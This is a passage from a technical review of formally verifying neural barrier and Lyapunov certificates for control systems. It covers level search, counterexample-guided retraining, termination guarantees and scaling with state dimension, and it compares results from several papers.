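With α = 2, the barrier condition requires −2x²V ≤ −2V wherever V ≤ 0. This holds because x² ≤ 1 there. Level 0 is therefore valid, and the system can never leave the interval from −1 to 1.

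The set at level −0.5 is |x| ≤ 0.707. At its edge, V rises at a rate of 0.5, so the system leaves the set. The same happens at every level between −1 and 0, because V is negative there, which makes its rate of change, −2x²V, positive.

Bisection would miss the valid level, 0. A search between −1 and 0 first tests −0.5, which fails. It then discards everything above −0.5, and every level it tests afterwards also fails.

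### When bisection works

Bisection works for the stronger condition that H ≤ 0 at every state in the set. Suppose a level c passes, meaning that H ≤ 0 and h ≤ 0 wherever V ≤ c and that this set does not touch the sides of the box. Every lower level also passes, because its set lies inside the set for c. A failure at one level therefore rules out all higher levels, so repeatedly halving the range converges to the highest level that passes.

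The barrier condition for level c is H ≤ −α(V − c) wherever V ≤ c. Its right side depends on c, so the argument for bisection no longer applies. No other argument can replace it, because in the example the condition holds at level 0 but fails at level −0.5 for every α. At the edge of the lower set, where V = −0.5, the right side is zero but V' is 0.5. The lower set is not even invariant, so bisection also fails for invariance alone.

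*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) describes this difference as a deliberate trade. The original barrier certificates did not allow V to rise anywhere in the set, which made every sublevel set invariant. Later researchers required only one sublevel set to be invariant so that more functions would qualify.

Bisection with the barrier condition is still sound, because the solver has checked whichever level the search returns, but that level may be a poor one. Lowering the level in "wherever V ≤ c" while leaving the right side at −αV is unsound. In the example, that query passes at −0.5, although the system leaves the set.

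The same distinction exists in discrete time. If V(f_π(x)) ≤ V(x) throughout a sublevel set of V, that set and all lower sublevel sets are invariant. The conditions that Yang and colleagues verify require only that the next state stays at or below level 0, so passing doesn't show that the set at level −0.1 is invariant, and failing doesn't rule out invariance at level 0.1.

### One minimisation instead of many queries

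With the stronger condition, a single optimisation can replace the whole search. Call a state in the box bad if

- h(x) ≥ 0,
- H(x, ∇V(x)) ≥ 0, or
- it lies on a side of the box through which the system could leave.

Let c* be the smallest value of V among the bad states. For any c below c*, the set V ≤ c contains no bad state. All its states meet the constraint, V cannot rise, and the system cannot leave through a side, so the set is certified. The solver does not have to find c* exactly, because proving that c* is at least b certifies every level below b.

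If a smooth V has its minimum inside the box, the gradient is zero there, so H = 0. The state with the lowest V then counts as bad, and the search certifies nothing. Choosing a low level c1 and ignoring the second kind of bad state wherever V < c1 fixes this. Every level c from c1 up to c* is still certified, because the system would have to cross states with V just above c to leave the set at level c, and the control can push V down there.

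The search slightly enlarges the ellipse used earlier as a certificate for the cart, V(x) = x1² + 0.5·x1x2 + x2² − 0.9. Among states that reach the end of the track, the smallest V is 0.0375. Outside a tiny core around the origin, the smallest V with H ≥ 0 is about 1.54, and on the sides of the box |x1| ≤ 1.5, |x2| ≤ 1.5 it is 1.21. The smallest of these three values gives c* = 0.0375. Raising the level from 0 to just below c* increases the certified share of the true safe area from 55% to 57%. Stronger brakes would not enlarge this set, because the end of the track limits it.

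The core also makes certification possible in the example with one state variable. With c1 = 0.01, the only bad states left are those that violate the constraint or lie further out. The search then certifies every level from 0.01 to just below 0.44, where |x| reaches 1.2.

The verifier α,β-CROWN has an optimisation mode suited to this search. As Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, it splits boxes and computes bounds on them as in a proof, but drops any box whose lower bound on the objective is above the objective's value at the best solution found so far. Here, the objective is V and the solutions are bad states. The verifier also drops any box that the bounds show contains no bad state.

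Bisection needs ten yes/no queries to locate a level between −1 and 0 to within 0.001. The queries just below the threshold take the longest, because the solver has to prove a condition that holds with almost no margin. The minimisation does this only once, so it should be at most about ten times faster, and less in practice because failed queries often end quickly. It can also stop at any time and return a usable result, the smallest lower bound on V among the remaining boxes, whereas a yes/no query that runs out of time returns nothing.

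Statistical methods use a sampled version of the same minimum. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a correction by Lin and Bansal. In the sign convention used here, it takes the lowest learned value among sampled states from which the network's own policy leads to a violation, and keeps only the levels below it. Because the correction uses whole trajectories, it can allow a higher level than the conditions on H. But the estimated level can be too high if the sample misses the worst state, whereas a verifier's lower bound is never too high. A single outlier can also lower the level a lot, so the 2023 paper allows some violations in the sample, which weakens the guarantee.

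### What a tolerance costs

A solver with tolerance δ also treats states with h or H between −δ and 0 as bad. For the ellipse and δ = 0.01, the bad states around the origin reach up to V = −0.88. The core has to cover these states, but it takes up only 2% of the set's area and remains part of the certified set.

At the outer edge, the tolerance permanently removes states. States in the set must now satisfy |x1| < 0.99 instead of |x1| < 1, so the set shrinks by 1% along both axes and loses 2% of its area. In n dimensions, a set that shrinks by 1% along every axis keeps 0.99^n of its volume. With six state variables, shrinking each axis by 1% removes 6% of the volume, and shrinking each by 5% removes 26%. An optimiser's tolerance of a millionth has little effect, but safety margins added during training, or bounds that are still loose when time runs out, can remove much of the set.

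### Searching for the largest level in Lyapunov work

Stability verification poses almost the same problem. The goal is to certify a large region of attraction, the set of states from which the system settles at its rest point, usually as a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function. The function must decrease along trajectories, which is a stronger condition than H ≤ 0, so a proof for one level also holds for lower levels as long as they stay outside the core.

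In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) adjust the level while branch and bound is running. They require V to decrease in a band c1 ≤ V ≤ c2. When a box fails, the program searches it for a real counterexample. If it finds one, it moves the nearer end of the band just past the value of V at that state and continues. Boxes that have already passed remain valid, because shrinking the band only removes requirements. This shortcut would be unsound with the barrier condition, because lowering c tightens the inequality and those boxes would need another check.

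Verification took 3 seconds for the double integrator, compared with 359 seconds for dReal. It took 21 hours for a cart-pole with four state variables, for which dReal returned no answer. These times compare two different solvers, so they don't show how much of the gain came from avoiding bisection. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the program could verify only a band 0.00001 wide, just above level 0.2. That is enough to prove the set V ≤ 0.2 invariant, but it doesn't show whether the quadrotor settles or whether a much higher level would pass.

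Other methods use variants of the same idea. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) checks small cubes around grid points and, if a cube fails, removes it and all points at higher levels. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) uses sum-of-squares programming to look for the largest sublevel set inside a verified region. This technique proves that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) covers the core with a separate bound and uses dReal or α,β-CROWN to check the rest of the set and the sides of the box.

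Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) give a recent discrete-time example in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They verify that V decreases throughout a square X, apart from a small area around the rest point. Then they choose a larger square that contains every state the system can reach from X in one step. Any step that leaves X therefore lands in the shell between the squares, and c* is the smallest V in that shell. If the system starts in X with V below c*, its next state has a still lower V, so it cannot be in the shell and must be in X. In practice they set the level slightly below c*.

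They also enlarge the square X without retraining. The solver checks successive rings around it until one fails, then computes c* for the larger square. The table gives the mean certified area over five runs for a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path. A PLNet is a network whose output always lies between two fixed multiples of |x|².

| Function | Pendulum, original square | Pendulum, enlarged | Vehicle, original square | Vehicle, enlarged |
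|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

For the pendulum, enlarging the square took 137 seconds on average with a PLNet and made the certified area six times larger, because the original square, rather than the function, had limited it. On the vehicle, the plain quadratic function ended up with a certified area more than twice that of the best network.

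Even the PLNet's first set filled only 23% of the pendulum's original square, although the solver had verified the decrease of V almost everywhere in the square. The level can be raised only until the set first touches the shell, so an elongated set leaves most of the square unused. In single runs with different limits on the PLNet's shape, the roundest sets filled 45% of the square and the least constrained ones 11%. The largest disc that fits in the square would fill 79% of it.

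### How to measure the size

Volume is the simplest measure of a safe set's size. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) estimates it by drawing a million uniform samples from a box of states and computing the share that falls in the set. This works in any dimension, but the result depends on the choice of box. It also doesn't show how much of the truly safe region the set covers, since a set that fills 10% of the box could contain nearly every safe state or only a small fraction of them.

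Wrongly including unsafe states also increases a set's volume, so a fair comparison has to hold safety fixed. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) therefore adjusts each learned function to a statistical safety level of 99.99% before comparing volumes.

Givens and colleagues did something similar for their aircraft pursuit problem, where the exact answer is known. They adjusted the level of each network until it met a given limit on unsafe states marked as safe, then measured the region marked as unsafe. In three dimensions, the exact unsafe region fills 8.63% of the state space. DeepReach's region filled 8.54% under the loosest of three limits and 9.00% under the strictest. The excess under the strictest limit is 4% of the exact unsafe region but only 0.4% of the safe set, because the safe set is about ten times as large.

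The paper's own method, which trains the network to err on the safe side, produced a smaller unsafe region than DeepReach at matched safety in three dimensions, but an almost identical one in six. Still, a filter using DeepReach with a shifted level had to intervene more often than one using the paper's method to reach the same collision rate. These results can differ because volume counts all states equally, while the intervention rate depends on which states the machine visits.

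In low dimensions, a grid solution gives the true safe set for comparison. Even then, total volume reveals little about the shape of the boundary. *Contract2Reach* (2026) objects to volume-based measures for this reason, since samples near the boundary have little effect on them. For instance, a certified set that closes a narrow gap between two obstacles loses almost no volume, but a robot whose safety filter uses that set can no longer pass through the gap.

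Yang and colleagues' true feasible rate is the fraction of the policy's own safe states that the certified set contains. A state that fails only after their 100 simulated steps still counts as safe, so the measured rate can be slightly too low. The same shrinkage along each axis also gives a lower rate when there are more dimensions. Their certified sets for the cart-pole and the robot arm both have a rate of 0.40. If each were a uniformly shrunken copy of the policy's safe set, the cart-pole's set, which has four variables, would be 20% shorter along every axis, while the robot arm's, which has six, would be 14% shorter.

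### The policy sets a ceiling

A proof for a fixed policy can certify only states that are safe under that policy. Training the network longer or using a better solver cannot remove this limit.

Suppose the cart's policy brakes with only half the available force until the cart stops. The stopping distance is then x2² instead of x2²/2, and the area of the policy's safe set is 3.77 instead of 5.33. The true feasible rate does not measure this loss, because it is calculated relative to the policy's own safe set. A certificate that covered this set perfectly would have a rate of 1 but contain only 71% of the states from which the cart could stay safe.

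Checking for the best control at each state removes this limit. If that is too hard, an engineer can certify a set for each of several policies and take the union of those sets. The union is safe because, from any state in it, at least one of the policies can keep the system inside that policy's certified set.

### Finding out where the missing states went

The share of the true safe set that a proof under a fixed policy certifies is the product of three ratios:

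- the policy's safe set relative to the true safe set;
- the largest valid sublevel set of the network relative to the policy's safe set;
- the certified set relative to that largest valid sublevel set.

A weak policy lowers the first ratio, an inaccurate network lowers the second, and loose bounds lower the third. The first ratio is 71% for the half-braking cart. If the network captures 90% of the policy's safe set and the solver certifies 95% of what the network allows, the product of the three ratios is about 60%. The true feasible rate would be 86% because it excludes the first ratio.

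Minimising over levels helps show how much of the uncertified part of the safe set is due to the solver and how much is due to the network. Suppose the solver has certified all levels below −0.12 and found a real violation of the same conditions at V = −0.11. A perfect solver could then raise the certified level by at most 0.01, so any large improvement has to come from retraining the network. If the lowest violation found is at −0.02 instead, more solver time may recover much of the uncertified part.

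One can test the current policy by simulating a different policy from states where the current one fails. If the other policy keeps the system safe from one of those states, the failure there was due to the current policy. In low dimensions, a grid solution gives the full ratio.

On Yang and colleagues' cart-pole and robot arm tasks, the certified sets miss 60% of the states that are safe under the policy. This figure excludes states that only a better policy could keep safe, and MILP is exact apart from small numerical tolerances. The loss must therefore come from the networks, or from testing them only at level 0.

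## How does a failed check help to repair the function?

Lowering the level helps only when a network's errors lie near the edge of its set. Other errors require retraining. When a check fails, the solver returns a counterexample, a state at which the network is wrong, and retraining can start there. Most methods use the loop that Chang and colleagues used with dReal, in which a learner retrains the network on each counterexample until the verifier proves that none is left.

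Researchers call this use of failed checks counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) traces the method to automatic software synthesis, and describes it as surprising that it works on so many problems with such an imprecise learner. The imprecision only makes synthesis take longer, because the verifier still has to prove the result.

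### Cheap searches before expensive proofs

A newly trained value network usually has many counterexamples, but each MILP check returns only one. The final check of the robot dog's network took 312 seconds. Even if a failed check took a tenth of that, finding a thousand counterexamples one by one would take almost nine hours.

Yang and colleagues therefore run a faster search before the solver. Each iteration starts from a batch of 1,000 random states inside the set and moves them for ten steps towards larger h or larger V(f_π(x)), without leaving the set. Every violation it finds goes into a dataset, and the learner trains on samples from that dataset. MILP runs only after the search has found nothing for some time. If MILP finds a counterexample, the search and training resume.

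The uphill search works poorly near the edge of the set, where V = 0. A state can leave the set in one time step only if it is already close to this edge, so the invariance counterexamples are there. But V(f_π(x)) rises fastest in almost the same direction as V(x), and that direction leads straight out of the set.

Suppose the edge of the set is locally a straight line with the set to its left, and the search has reached a state inside the set, 0.002 from the edge. The gradient of V points in the direction n = (1, 0), and the gradient of V(f_π(x)) in the direction g = (0.96, 0.28). Plain backtracking starts with a step of 0.1 along g, which lands outside the set, and repeatedly shortens the step by a fifth until the new state is inside. That takes 18 reductions, and the state moves only 0.0005 along the edge. The nearest counterexample may be much further along the edge.

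Boundary-guided backtracking, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, also turns the step. It uses a second direction b, which is (g·n)g − n scaled to length 1. This direction is at right angles to g and points back into the set; here it is (−0.28, 0.96). After s reductions, the step is

0.1 · 0.8^s · (0.5^s·g + (1 − 0.5^s)·b).

After only two reductions, this gives (0.0019, 0.051), which stays inside the set and moves a hundred times as far along the edge. The step always includes some of g, so a short enough step still increases V(f_π(x)).

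The table compares three searches by the time spent on retraining, including failed checks but not the final proof. The projection method moves the state back onto the edge after every step. "Limit" means the search produced no certificate in 100,000 iterations.

| Task | Projection | Plain backtracking | Boundary-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 31 s | 55 s | 31 s |
| Unicycle | limit | 3,964 s | 175 s |
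| Cart-pole | 1,277 s | 4,590 s | 83 s |
| Point mass | limit | 3,199 s | 322 s |
| Robot arm | limit | limit | 854 s |
| Robot dog | limit | 3,436 s | 334 s |

On the robot arm, the new search found hardly any counterexamples after about 10,000 of its 25,200 iterations. From then on, most new counterexamples came from failed MILP checks.

### Why retraining shrinks the safe set

An invariance counterexample is a state inside the set whose successor lies outside, for instance with V(x) = −0.02 and V(f_π(x)) = 0.03. Training can repair it by adding the successor to the set or by removing x. Yang and colleagues use the loss V(f_π(x)) − V(x), which doesn't favour either repair. If V(x) rises to 0.06 and V(f_π(x)) to 0.04, the loss falls from 0.05 to −0.02, but both states are now outside the set. If a state in the set violates the constraint, training can repair this only by removing the state.

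Removing states from the set can also create new counterexamples. In the one-variable example used for MILP, the next state is 0.9x and every state with |x| ≤ 1 is safe. If training removes the states around 0.5, the state 0.55 becomes a counterexample because its next state, 0.495, is no longer in the set. Removing 0.55 then makes 0.61 a counterexample, and so on up to the edge.

In the worst case, repair leaves an empty set, which passes both checks because they restrict only states with V ≤ 0. This happened on the robot arm when Yang and colleagues trained on counterexamples alone. The loop ended after 3,500 iterations with a true feasible rate of 0.000.

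Earlier methods counteract the shrinkage by also lowering V at random states. This enlarges the set but adds unsafe states, which the search then has to find and remove. Yang and colleagues lower V only at entering states, which are states outside the set that meet the constraint and move into the set in one step. Adding such a state to a valid set keeps the set valid. In the one-variable example, if the set has shrunk to |x| ≤ 0.8, the entering states extend to 0.889. Once those are added, the new entering states extend to 0.988, and the set can then grow back to 1.

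The method, called entering state regularization, draws 1,000 random states per iteration and keeps those with

h(x) ≤ −0.01, V(x) > 0 and V(f_π(x)) ≤ −0.01.

The margins are there because lowering V at one state also lowers it at nearby states, which may not be safe. The argument can fail during training, since the set is not yet valid and may later stop containing the successor. But the set usually becomes smaller than the truly safe region early on, and after that most states that enter it are safe.

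| Task | Counterexamples only | Random states | Entering states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.897 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| Unicycle | 0.671 | 0.907 | 0.911 |
| Lane keeping | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| Cart-pole | 0.014 | 0.207 | 0.404 |
| Point mass | 0.180 | 0.549 | 0.594 |
| Robot arm | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.403 |

These are true feasible rates. Most of the gain comes from having something to counteract the shrinkage, and on several tasks random states do about as well as entering states. The clearest exception is the cart-pole, where the rate with entering states is nearly twice the rate with random states. On the robot arm the two rates are nearly equal, but the loop took 79,300 iterations with random states and 25,200 with entering states.

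### Four ways to fail

Despite their success on all nine tasks, Yang and colleagues don't claim that their loop always succeeds. They list four ways in which it can fail even if a valid function exists:

- The search keeps finding counterexamples that training cannot eliminate, so the solver never gets to run. The search may be too inefficient, or the network may forget earlier corrections while learning new ones.
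- The search finds nothing, but the solver keeps finding violations.
- A check takes longer than the time limit.
- V becomes positive everywhere and the set disappears. Entering states can't bring it back, because there is no set left to enter.

A learner that concentrates on recent failures risks forgetting what it learned earlier. One safeguard is to draw only a tenth of the samples near the latest counterexample, as Solanki and colleagues did.

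### Retraining on whole regions

Clement and colleagues address the second failure. A gradient search explores only near its starting points, so it can miss violations elsewhere and call the solver too early. They try to map all the violating regions instead.

Listing the regions where the function violates either condition exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the method learns an approximation. It samples states, labels each one by whether it violates either condition, and trains an ensemble of decision trees on random resamples of the data. Each tree divides the state space into boxes. The method keeps the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating, which should cover a chosen share of the violating volume with high confidence. It then draws states from these boxes, discards those that violate neither condition, and retrains the network on the rest. If too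 few remain, it searches for more around the violations it has already found.

The boxes don't have to be accurate, because the method checks every drawn state before using it. The final proof still has to come from MILP, because a map that covers 95% of the violating volume can miss a small violating region altogether.

Clement and colleagues compared this with their rerun of Yang and colleagues' method. They used its four tasks and added RoboRacer, a model race car that has to avoid obstacles. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, and the time limit was two and a half hours.

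| Task | Feasible rate, gradient search | Feasible rate, enumeration | Time, gradient search | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Cart-pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| RoboRacer | none | 61.6% | timeout | 1,729 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Among the tasks that both methods solved, coverage increased substantially only on the robot arm. On the cart-pole it fell slightly, by an amount well within the standard deviations of almost five points. Clement and colleagues attribute this result to the task's curved boundaries, which boxes fit badly.

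One experiment tested whether random samples of violations would give the same gains by replacing the boxes with uniform sampling and keeping everything else the same. On the pendulum, enumeration needed 1,563 iterations on average and uniform sampling 1,934. On the robot arm, enumeration needed 2,129 iterations, while uniform sampling had produced no certificate after 5,000. In the arm's six-dimensional state space, few random states land in the remaining violations.

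The baseline's run times on the robot arm varied widely, with a mean of 7,955 seconds and a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds over three runs. These figures are possible only if one run took more than five hours, far beyond the stated limit, and the other two averaged about 2,000 seconds or less. Those two runs were about as fast as enumeration, so the main advantage of enumeration here may be that it avoids the occasional very slow run. Its advantage is more consistent on the cart-pole, where the same calculation shows that every baseline run took over an hour and a half.

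Yang and colleagues originally needed 859 seconds for the robot arm and 255 for the cart-pole, including the final proof. The rerun baseline took about 9 and 33 times as long and had higher feasible rates on both tasks. Tuning may explain both differences. Clement and colleagues tuned each method for a high feasible rate and few solver calls, ignoring total time. This favours settings that train for longer and keep more of the set.

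The baseline's search may also have differed. Clement and colleagues describe it only as projected gradient descent. If it lacked the boundary-guided turn, its slow runs are unsurprising, since plain backtracking took Yang and colleagues 4,590 seconds on the cart-pole. Enumeration was slower than the original published times on all four shared tasks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for larger sets on the robot arm than for a general gain in speed.

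### Does the loop have to end?

A failed check doesn't generally help to repair the function, because retraining changes the function everywhere and the new version may be no closer to a valid one. The retraining loop in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) runs until it succeeds or someone stops it. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) sets a time limit and counts reaching it as failure.

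Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, prove that a more restricted loop does end. After ordinary training, they freeze every layer except the last. The output is then a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, and only the weights can change. In the simplest version, the conditions on the output B are

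B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;

B(x) ≤ 0 at every state in a given starting set;

B(f_π(x)) ≤ γB(x) at every state in the region, for a fixed γ ≥ 0.

At any single state, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the weights. A counterexample therefore rules out the current weights and all others on the same side of a flat surface in weight space.

With a single weight between 0 and 1, this works like bisection. Suppose the valid values run from 0.60 to 0.62. The learner tries 0.5, and the counterexample rules out everything up to 0.5. The learner then tries 0.75, the middle of what remains, and continues the same way. Each failure at least halves the interval, so the learner needs at most six checks. A learner that tried 0.01, 0.02 and so on could need sixty.

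With many weights, the learner picks a point called the analytic centre, which stays well away from all the limits found so far. If the set of valid weights contains a ball of radius ε, the learner needs at most on the order of N²/ε² iterations, where N is the number of weights. If no choice of weights satisfies all the limits, no last layer can work with the frozen part, and the whole network needs retraining.

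The bound is of little use as a limit on running time. For the double integrator, Chen and colleagues use five outputs, with a matrix in place of γ, which gives 55 weights in the last layer. With ε = 0.01, N²/ε² is about 30 million solver calls. The guarantee also covers only the last layer. The outer loop, which retrains the rest of the network, still has a maximum number of rounds.

The adjustment helped, but some runs still failed. Chen and colleagues ran each setting eight times with a limit of two hours. With MILP as the verifier, the adjustment raised successes on the double integrator from three to five. All eight runs on a quadrotor with six state variables succeeded with or without it. With α,β-CROWN, successes rose from one to four on the double integrator and from one to six on the quadrotor.

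The proof doesn't apply to the conditions that Yang and colleagues verify. Their invariance condition applies only inside the set, so each state x must satisfy V(x) > 0 or V(f_π(x)) ≤ 0. Suppose one valid function has the values 1 at x and 3 at its successor, so both states are outside its set. Another valid function has the values −3 and −1, so both states are inside. Their average has the values −1 and 1, which violates the condition because x is inside the set and its successor is outside. The valid weights therefore need not form a convex set, and a counterexample no longer rules out all weights on one side of a flat surface.

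One could also use the linear condition for a value function, but it is stricter because it must hold outside the set as well. With γ between 0 and 1, it forces every trajectory that stays in the region towards the set, but many safe sets don't attract the states around them.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) drops the separate verifier. It computes the training loss over whole sets of states instead of samples, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. But training may never reach zero loss, so the paper reports how often it succeeds from ten random starts.

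A loop that runs out of time can still return something useful if it keeps its last certificate, as Solanki and colleagues' loop did. Yang and colleagues' loop has no earlier certificate to return, because it checks only level 0 and stops at the first success. Searching for a valid lower level after each failed check could provide one, but each round would take more solver time.

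## How many dimensions and neurons can be handled?

A repair loop may call its solver dozens of times, so each check has to be quick. The proofs described so far cover at most eight state variables. The number of neurons is less of an obstacle. With two state variables, one program checked a network of about a thousand neurons in seconds.

### Why the worst case is exponential

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A small construction shows why by turning a logical formula into a network V that reaches zero only if the formula can be true.

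Suppose the formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", all of which must hold. Each letter gets a state variable between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For this clause, the network contains the neuron

ReLU(b − a − c),

which is 1 if B is true and A and C are false, and 0 for every other combination of true and false. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network also contains the term a − ReLU(2a − 1), and the same for b and c. This term is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. The sum of all the terms, V, is never negative, and it is 0 exactly where every clause is true.

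A solver that can always decide whether some state has V(x) ≤ 0 can therefore decide whether any such formula can be true. Every known algorithm for that problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Counting the states with V(x) ≤ 0 is even harder, because it means counting all the ways to make the formula true, which is #P-hard. Clement and colleagues therefore only approximate the regions where a network fails.

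But the construction needs one state variable for each letter in the formula. With a fixed number of state variables and layers, the number of linear pieces grows only as a power of the network's width, though the power can be large. In two dimensions, a first layer of 32 neurons cuts the state space into at most 529 pieces, and a second layer can cut each of those into up to 529. The table gives these upper limits and the number of boxes if a solver cuts every axis into ten parts.

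| State variables | Pieces, two layers of 32 | Pieces, two layers of 64 | Boxes, ten per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 280,000 | 4.3 million | 100 |
| 4 | 1.7 billion | 460 billion | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1.3 trillion | 6,900 trillion | 1 million |

Doubling the width multiplies the maximum number of pieces by 15 in two dimensions and by about 5,000 in six. Trained networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum, and a method that checks only the surface V = 0 can ignore most of them. In the SEEV paper, Zhang and colleagues verified a network with two layers of 512 neurons for the two-variable Darboux system in 3.3 seconds, because its boundary crossed only 15 pieces. The older exact method took over ten minutes.

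### The same networks in two solvers

Vertovec and colleagues tested dReal and their own program, which uses linear bounds, on the same tanh networks. Both ran on a desktop with an i7-6700K processor (2015) and a GTX 1060 graphics card (2016).

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Regions | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
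| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no comparison |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no comparison |

The first four systems have no control input. The dynamics of Barrier 2 contain an exponential and a squared sine, while those of Barrier 3 and Darboux are polynomial. Barrier 4 is a drone that flies past an obstacle under a fixed steering law. In 2D-Control, two inputs steer a point around a disc. In the cart-pole task, a force of up to 10 newtons must keep the cart within two metres of the centre of its track.

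In the cases that both solvers finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than dReal. Some of that speedup comes from the graphics card, which dReal hardly uses.

The same results show that neurons and state variables affect verification time differently. Checking one region took 0.7 to 1.6 milliseconds with the 64 × 64 networks and 16 milliseconds with the Darboux network, which has about 15 times as many weights, so the time per region grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. State variables instead affect the number of regions. If the regions were evenly spread, Barrier 2 would have 38 per axis and the cart-pole 42. The cart-pole needed two thousand times as many regions as Barrier 2 at almost the same resolution because it has two more axes.

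At 42 regions per axis and the same speed, a system with six state variables would take 43 days to verify, and one with eight would take about 200 years. A computer 42 times as fast could handle only one more state variable in the same time. Tighter bounds help more as the dimension grows. If they allow regions twice as wide, the solver needs a sixteenth as many in four dimensions and a sixty-fourth as many in six. This is a good reason to work on better slope bounds for tanh, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2026.

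For the cart-pole, the formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify sets no condition on the sides of the box where the pole's angle or one of the speeds reaches its limit. Unless the certified set stays clear of those sides, the proof covers the cart only until the pole tilts by 30 degrees or a speed limit is reached. The results for the cart-pole and 2D-Control also hold only if the program uses the corrected bound on the control term instead of the printed one.

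### Results that look comparable but are not

The next table puts proofs by different methods side by side. The times are for the final, successful check.

| Source and method | State variables | Hidden layers | What the solver proved | Time | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues, dReal | 2, plus time | 16 | error of at most 0.243 over one second | 1.5 h | exact |
| Vertovec and colleagues, dReal | 2 | 64, 64 | barrier condition, no control | 0.5 h | exact |
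| Vertovec and colleagues, linear bounds | 4 | 64, 64 | barrier condition, best control | 0.6 h | exact |
| Yang and colleagues, MILP, robot arm | 6 | 32, 32 | discrete-time invariance, fixed policy | 5.5 s | linear |
| Yang and colleagues, MILP, robot dog | 5 | 32, 32 | discrete-time invariance, fixed policy | 312 s | replaced by a network |
| Exact ReLU method of 2023, spacecraft | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | boundary condition, best control | 3.9 h | exact |
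| SEEV, eight-variable system | 8 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | boundary condition, no control | 22 s | exact |

A direct comparison needs the same network and the same condition. Vertovec and colleagues' test of dReal against linear bounds has both, as does the test of SEEV against the 2023 method. But most of the rows above differ in several ways at once. For instance, the robot arm's 5.5 seconds don't show that MILP is faster than linear bounds, because the arm has linear dynamics, a fixed policy and a smaller network, which Yang and colleagues trained to be easy to check.

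Even results for the same system can be hard to compare. On a cart-pole, verification took 172 seconds with MILP and 2,147 seconds with linear bounds. But the MILP method checked one given policy and used a network in place of the true dynamics, while the linear-bound method covered the true dynamics and every control.

The row with eight state variables also makes the methods look more general than they are. Yang and colleagues point out that most earlier verified systems with four to eight variables were of a special kind, in which the variables are successive derivatives of one quantity, so only the last variable's rate of change needs its own equation. The eight-variable system in the table is of this kind.

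Researchers have learned value functions for a quadrotor with 13 state variables, but without a proof that they are correct. Dividing each axis into just ten parts would split that state space into ten trillion boxes.

### Training networks that are easier to check

Simplifying the network during training requires no special structure in the system, so it is the most widely applicable way to reduce the computation needed for verification. Yang and colleagues verified systems with up to six state variables this way, and the SEEV paper reports results for up to eight.

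Judging by the upper limit on the number of pieces, however, the fourfold reduction that Yang and colleagues achieved in value networks would not offset one extra state variable. For two layers of 32 neurons, going from four to six state variables raises that limit 770-fold, or about 28-fold per variable. Yang and colleagues also expect the difficulties to persist as the dimension grows.

### Systems in which more never leads to less

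Li and colleagues criticise many earlier verifiers for either scaling poorly or depending on a structure that makes them hard to apply elsewhere. The methods that handle far more than eight variables depend on such a structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certify systems with thousands of variables under two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the system is monotone, meaning that raising a state variable or an input never lowers any variable at the next step. In a simple traffic model, for example, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars on another stretch at the next step. The second assumption is that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. Congestion limits have this property, because adding cars to an overcrowded road leaves it overcrowded.

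Under these assumptions, Alavi and colleagues prove that a system is safe if and only if it has a monotone certificate, so nothing is lost by training only monotone networks. Such a certificate is easy to check on a box. Let a be the corner where every variable is lowest and b the corner where every variable is highest. V is smallest at a, and V at the next state is largest if the system starts at b. So invariance holds on the whole box if

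V(a) > 0 or V(f(b)) ≤ 0.

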